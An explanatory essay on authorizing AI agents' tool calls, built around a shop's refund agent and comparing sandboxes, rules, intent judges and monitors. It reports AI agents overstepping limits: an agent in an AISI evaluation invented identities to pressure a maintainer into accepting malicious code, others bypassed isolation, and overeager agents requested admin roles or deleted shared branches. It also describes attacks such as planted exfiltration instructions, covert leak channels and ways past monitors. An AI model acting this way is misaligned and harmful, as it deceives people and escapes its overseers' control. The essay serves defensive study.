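Checking actions against fixed rules is weaker when the decision depends on facts that nobody has recorded. A refund on order 1183 for $80, to the original payer, satisfies both of the shop's rules. The shop could add a third rule that the order number must appear on the customer's ticket. That would block the refund, but it would also do so if the customer had written "the other parcel was broken too" without giving a number. To tell the two cases apart, the system would have to interpret what the customer asked for. Fatmi leaves such interpretation out of Faramesh because it would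 end the guarantee that the same inputs always give the same answer.

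## The case for judging whether an action matches the user's intent

People who favour intent evaluation want the check to compare the action with the user's request, because the tool call alone may not show whether the user wanted it. For example, a refund on order 1183 is the same call whether or not the customer mentioned a second broken parcel.

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of auto mode as the default describes a case from inside the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role gave far more access than the request needed. A flat ban on the role would also have stopped Claude, but it would get in the way of other work for which the company may need that role.

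### What "intent" means here

None of these systems can read a mind, whether the user's or the model's. Errico writes that anyone outside a model can observe its inputs and outputs but can't reliably determine its intent. The designers therefore use the word for something they can check. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, separate three meanings:

- **Expressed intent** is the request as the user stated it in a trusted message.
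- **Inferred intent** is the software's interpretation of that request.
- **Authorized intent** is the part of the interpretation that the existing permissions allow.

Suppose a customer writes, "My lamp arrived broken, please sort it out." That sentence is the expressed intent. The software might infer that the customer wants a refund or a replacement. If the shop's agent has no permission to send replacements, only the refund can be authorized.

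Anthropic also distinguishes an action the user authorized from one that merely relates to the user's goal. It instructs the classifier model that judges actions in auto mode to treat everything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

In these systems, intent means evidence of what the user authorized. The agent's motive doesn't matter, so the same check can stop a hijacked agent, a careless one and an overeager one. But it can't detect a model that pursues a hidden goal through ordinary-looking actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives this warning about OpenAI's system and recommends other kinds of monitoring for hidden goals, including monitoring the model's written reasoning.

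### Four classes of action

Errico's AARM specification sorts the actions that need special handling into four classes, according to how much the context can change the decision.

| Class | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Deleting the production database | Deny, whatever the context |
| Allowed by policy, denied in context | Reading customers' personal data and then emailing an outside address | Deny, because the sequence doesn't fit the request |
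| Denied by policy, allowed in context | Deleting database records after the user asked to "clean up my test data" | Allow, or ask a person to confirm |
| Deferred | Replacing a credential outside the usual maintenance window, after an ambiguous request | Suspend until more information arrives |

In the shop, an unmentioned refund on order 1183 belongs to the second class. If the customer writes "the other one was broken too" but has three other orders, the refund belongs to the fourth class, and the agent should ask which order the customer means.

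To classify an action, the system keeps a record of the session. After action *n*, the record is

*C*ₙ = *C*ₙ₋₁ ∪ {*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ, δₙ}

where *a*ₙ is the action, *o*ₙ is its output, and δₙ is a set of signals the system calculates, such as how sensitive the data was. One signal is semantic distance, a measure of how far the agent has drifted from the original request. In Errico's example, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales for the company's leaders. The agent queries the customer table and then tries to email an outside partner, and the record gives that email a distance of 0.72. A high distance is a reason for more scrutiny, a person's approval or a deferral.

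Some of this doesn't require judging intent. Errico's sample policy for the second class blocks any email to an outside address once the agent has read personal data, and PCAS showed that a fixed rule can do that. The third class is harder to reduce to rules because it requires judging whether "my test data" covers these records.

### Which actions reach Claude Code's classifier

Claude Code's auto mode is the most fully documented system of this kind. Anthropic designed it with three tiers, so that the classifier judges only actions that could do real damage:

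1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search, run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set, such as permission to run a project's tests.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them afterwards through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and the launch of other agents.

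Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command, which many users set to avoid prompts. If these rules stayed in force, the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

Anthropic's current documentation adds exceptions. Changes to sensitive files, such as startup scripts and Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier even when a user's rule allows them. If Claude Code recognizes that a command would delete the user's home folder or something equally critical, it normally sends the command to the user instead. In a terminal, Claude Code denies the command if nobody responds within two minutes.

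The classifier was originally Claude Sonnet 4.6 and is now Sonnet 5 by default. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval methods for coding agents, ran auto mode with gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier, so the design doesn't depend on one Claude model judging another.

### Two stages and a shortened transcript

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action. Most actions pass and run. If the answer is yes, the model receives the same material again, except that the final instruction now tells it to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage clears most of the false alarms but also lets a few more dangerous actions through. It takes less computation than a fresh check because the model can reuse nearly all the processing from the first stage.

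In the original design, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations because an agent can use them to argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user implicitly approved it earlier. It also removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send a project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but an attempt to send passwords to an address the user didn't mention is reason enough to block the call.

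In Anthropic's tests, the classifier performed worse on a test set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's explanations and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Removing tool results also removes legitimate evidence. If an agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never gave that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a query result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation for coding, but it would be a bigger problem for the shop. A customer who asks for a refund on a broken lamp may not give an order number or a price. A judge with only the message and the tool call couldn't confirm that the lamp was order 1182 or that it cost $80.

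The shop would have to supply those facts from its own records. Similarly, Claude Code itself now checks the state of the project before running a command that could discard unsaved work, and passes the result to the classifier. A developer can also attach a note to a tool's result, and the classifier treats the note as information from the application.

### Working through "clean up old branches"

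The classifier's prompt combines fixed instructions with lists that users and administrators can edit. The fixed instructions require the classifier to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must evaluate the script's contents. It must also treat several commands joined together as one action.

The lists describe trusted places, prohibited actions and exceptions. By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the online copies of the project that were already configured when the session began. At launch, more than twenty block rules covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using untrusted code or services, and making changes that skip review or affect other people. The exceptions include installing software packages that the project already lists.

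Anthropic's configuration guide gives the current order of precedence:

1. A hard deny rule blocks the action, whatever the user asked for.
2. A soft deny rule blocks it unless one of the next two steps applies.
3. An exception can override a soft deny rule.
4. The user's explicit intent can also override a soft deny rule, but only if a message directly and specifically describes the action.

In the branch incident from Anthropic's log, the agent selected branches on the shared server by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, that command would go to the classifier because it changes something outside the project folder and no narrow rule permits it.

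The first stage should flag a mass deletion on a shared server. In the second stage, the model works out that the command would delete branches other people may be using. A block rule covers changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create, and no exception applies, so only the user's request could authorize the deletion. But "Clean up old branches" doesn't mention the server or any particular branch, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The classifier therefore blocks the command, and the agent has to find a safer way or ask.

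If the user then replies, "Delete `login-test` and `old-menu` from the shared server," the message can clear the block because it describes the exact action. Anthropic gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. "You can force-push" is too general to clear the block because it doesn't identify the branch.

Errico and Anthropic seem to differ on what a vague request authorizes. In AARM, "clean up my test data" can justify deleting records, while in auto mode "clean up my branches" doesn't justify deleting a batch of branches. Part of the difference is in the facts, since Errico's fuller version of the example specifies yesterday's data and assumes that the records belong to the user. But the designs also differ in who bears the burden of a vague request, since auto mode requires the user to spell out a destructive action that AARM may allow without a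 second message.

### Refusals and hand-offs

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction not to work around the block. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This limits how long a hijacked or persistent agent can keep trying variations, and it brings in a person when the classifier is blocking legitimate work.

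In an unattended session, there is nobody to ask. Anthropic wrote in March that Claude Code would end such a session at the limit, but according to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working. This is more convenient for long jobs, but it gives an unwatched agent more chances to find a variation of the action that isn't blocked.

A hand-off between agents can make an unauthorized task look authorized. Suppose the main agent decides, without being asked, to delete old branches and gives that job to a helper. The helper receives the main agent's instruction in place of a user message, so a classifier that monitors only the helper would find a clear request. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the helper starts, while the user's real request is still available for comparison.

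The classifier also checks each of the helper's actions. When the helper finishes, the classifier reviews its whole history in case something the helper read has hijacked it. If this review finds a problem, the main agent still gets the helper's report, with a warning at the top.

### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Codex uses a model to judge far fewer actions. In Auto-review mode, the agent works inside its usual sandbox, and a second agent reviews only the requests that would otherwise need a person's approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the main kinds, including commands that need to run outside the sandbox, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders, and calls to external tools that require approval.

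Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the volume with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user.

This makes the sandbox more important in Codex than in Claude Code's auto mode. If a Codex agent runs a command that deletes the only copy of a file in its workspace, the sandbox permits the deletion and no reviewer examines it. Claude Code sends that kind of shell command to its classifier, which has a rule against irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. With Codex, the shop would also have to mark its refund tool as requiring approval, or refunds would go through without review.

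The two reviewers also receive different evidence. OpenAI's reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, and lacks only the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only lookups. This reviewer could confirm from the order record that the lamp cost $80, but an instruction planted in a tool result can also reach it.

Both systems consider the user's authorization. OpenAI says the reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorized it. After a denial, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks it again. It can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Codex ends the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews.

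### Fixing the intent before the agent plans

Auto mode and Auto-review interpret the user's request when the agent proposes an action. By then the agent may have read hostile material and chosen a harmful tool. Zhu and Wang's system interprets the request before the agent chooses any tools, and turns it into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the request justifies.

The certificate comes only from the authenticated user's message and trusted details about it. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's earlier replies can't add to it. For a message asking for $80 back on order 1182, the main fields might be:

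```json
{
  "intent_classes": ["read", "refund"],
  "resource_bounds": { "orders": [1182] },
  "effect_bounds": { "max_refunds": 1, "max_amount_usd": 80 },
  "confidence": 0.94,
  "review_mode": "allow",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T15:30:00Z"
}
```

The system first uses the certificate to shorten the list of tools. A user who asks for a summary of this month's records gets an agent with tools for reading but no export tool, even though the agent's credential permits exports. If a hijacked agent tries to call a tool that isn't on its list, the system refuses the call.

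It then checks the arguments of each call. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, and the system rejects a call with 2350. In another, the user asks to delete record `rec-123`, and the system rejects a call to delete `rec-124`. The same checks would stop the shop's $800 refund and its unrequested refund on order 1183.

A request with several steps needs several certificates. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one they pick, the first certificate covers only searching and displaying. The system issues a second certificate for the deletion after the user chooses a record. When confidence in the interpretation is low, the agent has to ask for clarification.

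In Zhu and Wang's system, a certificate can only reduce the agent's existing permissions, so even a badly wrong one can't let the agent do something the organization has prohibited. But an inaccurate certificate can still let the agent go beyond what the user asked for. In their full trials with real models, the system carried out no unsafe actions but did accept some unsafe drafts for later review. Zhu and Wang identify the precision of the certificates as the main remaining problem.

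### Content can inform but not authorize

A certificate works best when the request contains the important details. Often the agent has to find them in documents, and the system then needs a way to use what the documents say without following any instructions they contain. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) propose the rule "Data can inform; only authority can authorize" in *AIRGuard*.

One name for this failure is "authority confusion". For example, a document might describe an outside web address as the place to send audit reports. The agent can learn from the document that the address exists, but the document's author has no right to decide where the user's files go. Sending them there is unauthorized even if the agent copied the address correctly. Checking for authority therefore goes further than tracing where a value came from, because a value can have a known source and still lead to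 an action nobody authorized.

AIRGuard keeps two records for this purpose. One describes how far to trust each source and target. The other describes the agent's authority, including who granted it, which targets it covers, which kinds of action it permits and when it expires. Only the user's task, a protected policy or explicit consent can grant authority, so the system treats a grant from a web page or tool result as invalid.

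Before a sensitive action, AIRGuard estimates the likely effects, for instance by inspecting a script to see whether it reads passwords. The estimate can lead to a stricter decision, such as asking the user, running the script in a sandbox or blocking it, but it can't authorize an action that the task didn't cover. The system also keeps a history, so it can respond when the agent reads a secret and then contacts an outside address.

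In one test, a task involved a helper script that secretly added a note to a presentation. Two rival defences let the script run because it seemed to fit the task. AIRGuard blocked it because the agent had authority to read, write and reply, but not to run programs. It also blocked an attempt to read the workspace folder, and the agent gave up on the task. AIRGuard stopped the attack through a broad restriction that would also stop a harmless script, rather than by judging this particular script. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that AIRGuard needs narrower grants of authority.

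Under this rule, the shop has to decide which text can authorize a refund, because no model can decide that for it. A note on an order that says "refund everything for this customer" clearly can't. The customer's email is less clear, because it is outside text that could contain anything, but it is also the request the agent is there to handle. The shop has to specify that a customer's message can authorize refunds only on that customer's own orders and within the shop's limits. Without those restrictions, an $800 refund would match the customer's intent because the customer clearly asked for it.

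### When the judge is wrong

The judge is also a language model, so it can misread a request or be tricked. Anthropic found that auto mode missed 17% of a small set of real overeager actions. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push. Elsewhere it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. During OpenAI's testing, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving commands without the user's consent.

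The designers' first reply is to keep persuasive text away from the classifier, as auto mode does with explanations and tool results. Some still gets through, because the classifier now also receives `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that often comes with the project. Anthropic doesn't let a project supply its own classifier settings, because a shared project could then include rules that excuse its own behaviour. An attacker might try to do the same with prose in `CLAUDE.md`.

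Their second reply is to add rules the judge may never waive. Auto mode now has a hard deny on sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks for it. This covers attacks like the one in Anthropic's internal exercise, where the harmful instructions came from the user.

But a hard deny rule is still a sentence that a model has to interpret, as is a limit the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". The stated limit can also disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the permission settings, which ordinary software applies before the classifier runs. These rules match the wording of a command, so a rule for commands that begin with `git push` misses the same push if an option is inserted between the two words. The classifier might still catch it because it has to judge commands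 by their effect.

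## What each control stops, and whether action authorization is a separate kind

Every control has gaps of its own, and the shop's six unwanted acts show where they are.

Suppose the shop runs all five mechanisms at once. Its scripts run under the sandbox profile, which lists the working folder and the order service. Its token for the payment service carries the scope `refunds:write`. A filter screens customers' messages, tool results and the agent's replies. The fixed rules cap each refund at $100, allow it only to the card used for the payment, and apply to each call separately. A model compares each tool call with the customer's message and the shop's order records. If each mechanism works as intended, the results are as follows.

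| Act | Sandbox | API gate | Filter | Fixed rules | Intent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** A script reads a key file | Stops | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops if the script's text reveals it |
| **B.** A call to the payroll API | Stops a script, misses a tool | Stops | Misses | Stops a tool, misses a script | Stops a tool, may miss a script |
| **C.** A reply contains another customer's card number | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses | Misses |
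| **D.** An $800 refund on an $80 order | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops | Stops |
| **E.** Ten $80 refunds to one account | Misses | Stops only a fast burst | Misses | Stops only with a running total | Stops those nobody requested |
| **F.** An unrequested refund on order 1183 | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops |

Only the sandbox reliably stops act A, because the operating system blocks the script from opening the file. The fixed rules approved the call to `run_code` before the script started, and they don't run again during the script. The API gate doesn't check file reads, and if the stolen key is valid, a service may accept it from the thief.

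The controls overlap most on act B. When a script calls the payroll API, the sandbox's proxy blocks the connection. The payroll service would also reject the token, so the shop is still safe if somebody adds payroll to the proxy's allowlist by mistake. When a tool makes the call from the harness, outside the sandbox, the gate, the fixed rules and the judge can each block it.

The output filter has to catch act C because a chat reply isn't a tool call. If the agent emails the card number instead, the email is a tool call, and a fixed rule can search its body for card numbers. Such a rule filters content at the point where action authorization happens, so the two controls differ little in this case.

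In act D, the rule checks the $800 refund against the $100 cap, while the judge checks it against the request and the price on record. A $95 refund on the same order is under the cap, so only the judge would stop it. If the customer had asked for the $800 refund, only the rule would be sure to stop it. The filter has a chance of preventing the mistake only when planted text caused it.

### Ten refunds need a running total

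Each refund in act E is for $80 and goes to the card that paid, so it passes both rules. No rule that receives only the current call can detect the pattern, because the tenth call contains no information about the nine before it. Uchibeke calls this pattern "structuring", the term for splitting a large payment into small ones to stay under a limit.

The remedy is a counter. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies a rule of this form. Let *s* be the total already paid to account *k* on day *w*, let *v* be the new payment and let *c* be the cap. The check allows the payment only if

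*s*(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*

The first two refunds bring the total to $160. The third would bring it to $240, over the $200 daily cap, so the check blocks it and the seven that follow. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied its own dates could reset the total by entering a new one.

The shop still has to decide what to count, since a total for each account misses a fraudster with ten accounts. It also needs a rule for failed payments. *Agenra* deducts from the quota when it admits a call, even if nobody knows whether the tool succeeded, and never restores the amount. Some customers will reach the limit because of refunds they never received, but a missing confirmation won't cause the shop to pay twice.

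Using counters that only go up also helps to catch badly written policies. Ray proves that software can determine in advance whether a set of simple caps on such counters will ever block anything. No method can do this for every policy if policies can use two counters that go down as well as up and rules that test whether those counters are zero.

Many agents lack this kind of memory. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most defences that ship with agents apply rules to one call or one prompt at a time, even though a planted instruction can produce a harmful sequence of calls that are each ordinary on their own. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly finds a gap between checking that each action is safe and ensuring that the whole task is. Memory also brings a risk, because the more a rule relies on details of earlier events, the more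 an attacker gains by writing false details into the record.

### Order 1183 needs the customer's message

The tool call, token, network connection and running totals for a refund on order 1183 are the same whether or not the customer mentioned a second broken lamp. Any control that uses only those facts will either allow a refund that nobody requested or block one that a customer is owed. To distinguish the two cases, it needs the customer's message or something derived from it.

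Ray tested whether models can use that kind of input. He took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, and made two versions of each. The action and the wording of the instruction were the same in both, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. A judge needs the source of the instruction to tell the versions apart, and one that received only the action would score 50% by design. When also given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. Weaker models gained little or nothing from the source: one with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%.

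The comparison doesn't have to happen afresh at every call. Like Zhu and Wang's intent certificates, the rules in *ToolFence* (2026) come from a model that interprets the request once, before any untrusted content can influence it. Each rule specifies a tool, a maximum number of calls and where each argument may come from. An argument can be fixed before execution, copied from a specified field in a specified tool's result or, if it carries no authority, left to the agent.

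In the shop example, the rule could allow one refund on order 1182 and set the amount to the price returned by the order lookup, so the customer wouldn't have to state it. The last two columns of the table overlap here, because a model interprets the request and a fixed rule enforces that interpretation.

### What a monitor can enforce

For some policies, giving a control more information doesn't help. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limits of any mechanism that monitors a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break a policy. Reference monitors and firewalls belong to this class, and so does a check on an agent's tool calls. The mechanism has a record of what the program has done and what it is about to do, but no information about what it will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

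Let σ be one run of the program, a sequence of steps that may never end, and let *P*(σ) mean that the run is acceptable. Schneider shows that such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold.

1. The policy judges each run on its own. A program satisfies it exactly when *P*(σ) is true for every run σ of that program.
2. Nothing later can repair a violation. If *P* is false for the opening steps of a run, it is false for every run that begins with those steps.
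3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. If *P*(σ) is false, there is some number *i* such that *P* is already false for the first *i* steps of σ.

Computer scientists call this kind of policy a safety property, meaning that some definite bad thing never happens. A $100 cap is a safety property because the run violates it as soon as the $101 refund is made. A daily cap is also a safety property, since one particular refund takes the total over the limit.

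The mechanism can therefore have a memory. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, which needs only two states:

| State | Program tries to read a file | Program tries to send a message | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and change state | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Halt | Allow |

Basin et al. (2012), who refine this theory, likewise place access control based on past actions among the policies a monitor can enforce.

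The shop might also want a policy that every customer with a broken lamp eventually gets a refund. This fails the third condition, because the refund could always come later. With a five-day deadline, the violation would happen at a definite moment, but the monitor still couldn't prevent it. As Schneider points out about a similar rule, a monitor can halt a program but can't stop time from passing. Blocking controls can stop bad refunds, but this means they can't ensure that the agent issues the refunds it should.

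Ray extends the result to agents, whose actions often can't be undone. Suppose a policy requires every payment to be followed by a confirmation. A mechanism that can hold a payment back could release it once the agent has produced the confirmation. A simple gate has to decide as soon as the agent proposes the payment. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the agent would have confirmed.

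Agents also differ from Schneider's programs in that a harness usually refuses one call and lets the agent continue, whereas his mechanism halts the program. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes models that find another unsafe route after a check blocks the direct one. When Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 succeeded only with it. The gate helped overall, but its refusals also changed what the agent did next.

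### Leaks and motives

Information flow, meaning what someone can learn about secret data from a program's behaviour, fails the first condition. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent end its reply with "Best wishes" if another customer has bought a safe, and "Kind regards" if not. The reply contains no personal data, and either ending is normal, but the choice of ending reveals whether the customer bought a safe. To detect the leak, the monitor would have to compare this run with a hypothetical one in which the customer's purchases were different.

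A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider notes that mechanisms said to prevent information flow actually enforce a policy that rules out some harmless runs along with the leak. The ban on sending messages after reading a file and the PCAS rule on outside emails are two examples, and both would block some of the shop's legitimate replies.

Whether Schneider's theorem is an obstacle to enforcing a policy on intent depends on what "intent" means. If it means what the customer's message authorizes, the theorem is no obstacle, because the message is part of the recorded run and the refund on order 1183 breaks the policy at a definite moment. The difficulty is deciding whether the message covers the refund. Ray separates the two problems. A gate can enforce a suitable policy exactly if something supplies it with correct facts. An amount or a date is easy to supply correctly, but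 whether an email contains personal data or a customer asked for something usually depends on a judge that makes mistakes.

If intent means the agent's motive, a monitor of actions cannot enforce a policy about it. An agent might refund order 1182 to be helpful or to earn trust for a later theft, and it would take the same steps either way. The monitor can act only if the theft begins and a rule covers it.

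### Acts that never reach the check

The rule against sending messages also works only if the monitor recognizes every way to send one. Schneider warned that some of those ways could be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) examines the same problem for agents. It identifies 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and determines which of them pass through each kind of enforcement point. A basic gateway in front of the tool servers is certain to cover only one. The harness's own permission checks cover five. A monitor in the operating system's kernel could cover 13, but it would lack information about the tool or session behind each action.

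Five of the routes bypass every enforcement point outside the kernel. Adding a gateway to the harness's checks gives the rules more to cover but doesn't close those routes. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend combining checks at different layers, such as the harness and the kernel.

The study also tested working systems with a fixed set of 15 actions, which covered four of the routes. ActPlane, the kernel-level product, did less well than the theory allows. It checked seven actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because it had no monitoring hook where they passed. The study measures only whether an action reached a check, not whether the check made the right decision. For the shop, "Stops" in the table therefore holds only while the action goes through the control.

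### Agents that used the access they had

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July 2026 that resembles act F but was much more serious. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

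In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

The agents didn't break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's other systems. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Some task prompts were also faulty, and led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits.

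Each control would have met the incident differently:

- **Sandbox.** A narrower network boundary, for instance one that allowed downloads but not posts, could have blocked much of the activity. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into this kind.
- **API gate.** The institute had little to gate, because the agent created its own accounts on outside services.
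- **Filter.** The developers' filters might have interrupted the work, but a test of hacking ability needs a model that is free to write about hacking.
- **Fixed rules.** A ban on posts, messages and new accounts outside the simulated network would have covered the main behaviours, if every route to the internet passed through the check.
- **Intent evaluation.** A judge could have recognized that deceiving a real maintainer was no part of attacking a simulated network, even if nobody had thought to write a rule about it. In the runs with faulty prompts, however, it would have had a misleading account of the task.

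AISI also plans monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions while an evaluation runs. If the monitoring can block an action before it takes effect, it is a form of action authorization. The maintainer's refusal was also action authorization, since a person reviewed a specific change and rejected it. However, AISI had no control over whether that person would be careful.

AISI doesn't yet know to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. That matters for understanding the model, but an authorization check wouldn't depend on it, because the messages to real people were outside the task whatever the agent believed.

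*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an "authority failure" and contrasts it with the "containment failure" at OpenAI in July, when agents under evaluation bypassed their isolation and reached other organizations' systems. Stronger isolation and narrowly limited credentials address containment failures most directly, because an agent that leaves its environment may no longer be subject to the checks on its tool calls.

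### An old mechanism or a new layer

The table's separate columns for fixed rules and intent evaluation don't settle whether action authorization is a new kind of control. Fatmi argues that it is a distinct layer. Identity systems determine who may use a service, protocols determine whether a message is well formed, and logs record what has already happened. None of these can refuse a particular action at the moment it would run, and Fatmi argues that this ability can't be derived from them without "reintroducing the same boundary under a different name".

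Uchibeke adds that the Open Agent Passport and PCAS use the same kind of check, developed independently, and takes this as a sign that the category is real. Errico objects that access control based on roles or attributes doesn't build up a record of the session. He wants AARM to define a category before vendors' own designs take over. Earlier work did this for security log monitoring and for Zero Trust, the principle that no part of a network is trustworthy by default.

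Uchibeke's company also offers some evidence from its public contest, in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into transferring money. At the easiest level, where the policy permitted most transfers, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, none of 879 did, but that level's policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, which would have blocked every transfer. The contest shows that persuading the model doesn't change a fixed rule, but it can't show how well a rule separates legitimate transfers from fraudulent ones, or that the authorization layer is new.

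On the opposing view, this is a reference monitor that enforces attribute-based access control on tool calls instead of file accesses. Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request based on attributes of the requester, the object, the action and the environment. The size of a refund is an attribute of the action, and the day's total is an attribute of the environment.

Surapani and colleagues treat the check at the tool call as an application of complete mediation and write that "no individual principle here is new". Some developers also describe their own systems as applications of existing ideas. *AgentGuard* (2026) checks tool calls with rules, a model and manual review, and presents this combination as attribute-based access control. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) calls the approach of hiding unauthorized tools from the agent "well-established" and claims only a new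 application of it.

Schneider's paper also supports this side. It already covered policies specific to one application, including one for online commerce: once a customer has paid, the seller's program may do nothing except provide the service. Fatmi's decision function takes an action, a policy and the current state, and the two-state machine for file reads uses the same three.

For fixed rules, the view that action authorization is not a separate kind is stronger. Fatmi's argument is partly true by definition, because any older system that gained a mandatory check on each action would count as having reintroduced the boundary, so no counterexample is possible. Errico's objection applies to systems that receive only fixed attributes, but a policy engine can use the session's history if the surrounding software supplies it. Errico also accepts existing policy languages as engines for AARM.

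Intent evaluation has a better claim to be new. Access control normally relies on attributes from a trusted record, such as a person's department or a file's owner. In act F, the decision depends on whether a sentence in an email covers a refund, and no record contains that attribute until a model or a person has interpreted the sentence. *MetaPermit* (2026) fits intent evaluation into access control by having a model infer attributes of the tool call for the policy to use. The model's instructions include checking whether the call departs from what the user originally intended. The policy then depends on an attribute that may be wrong and that an attacker may be able to influence.

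Surapani and colleagues make a similar claim about what is new. Like AIRGuard, their proposal would check at the tool call who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the request came from.

### What a separate category would change

The answer matters most to the people who write security standards and those who audit against them. Uchibeke proposes that standards bodies recognize "pre-action authorization" as a control category with five requirements:

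1. The organization defines in machine-readable form which tool calls an agent may make, and under what conditions.
2. A hook applies that policy before each tool call, independently of the model's reasoning.
3. Each agent has a verifiable credential that states what it may do.
4. A tamper-evident log records every decision.
5. Without a valid decision, the call doesn't run.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is instead adapting its existing security controls to AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes a project to develop overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls. (The project changed its name in October, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and modifies or supplements them for a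 particular use. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that this approach manages AI risks with methods similar to those used for any other software.

The planned uses include single agents and groups of agents, but the project's page, as updated on 20 October 2026, listed no draft or finished overlay for either. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) schedules the final versions of the whole series for 2027, if resources allow.

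The best argument for a separate category is that auditors might otherwise overlook the check. An auditor could approve the shop's access control because its agent has a narrow, short-lived token, even though that token permits acts D, E and F. With a separate heading, the auditor would have to ask whether anything examines a refund's amount. But NIST could achieve the same by adding that question to an existing access-control requirement. Uchibeke's paper maps the Passport to five families of controls in the existing catalogue, which suggests that most of the proposal would fit within those families.

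A new category could also be less strict than the old idea. The proposed wording requires a hook before each tool call, and the shop could meet it while its scripts reached the payment service directly. That setup would fail Anderson's 1972 requirement that the check run every time. The five requirements also don't specifically call for running totals or a comparison with the user's request, so a shop could meet all of them and still pay ten refunds to a fraudster, or refund order 1183 when nobody had asked.

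## Whether fixed rules, a model or a person should decide

Fatmi keeps judgements of intent out of Faramesh so that its decisions stay repeatable. Errico and the makers of coding agents give up repeatability because rules alone can't distinguish a deletion the user asked for from one nobody wanted. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

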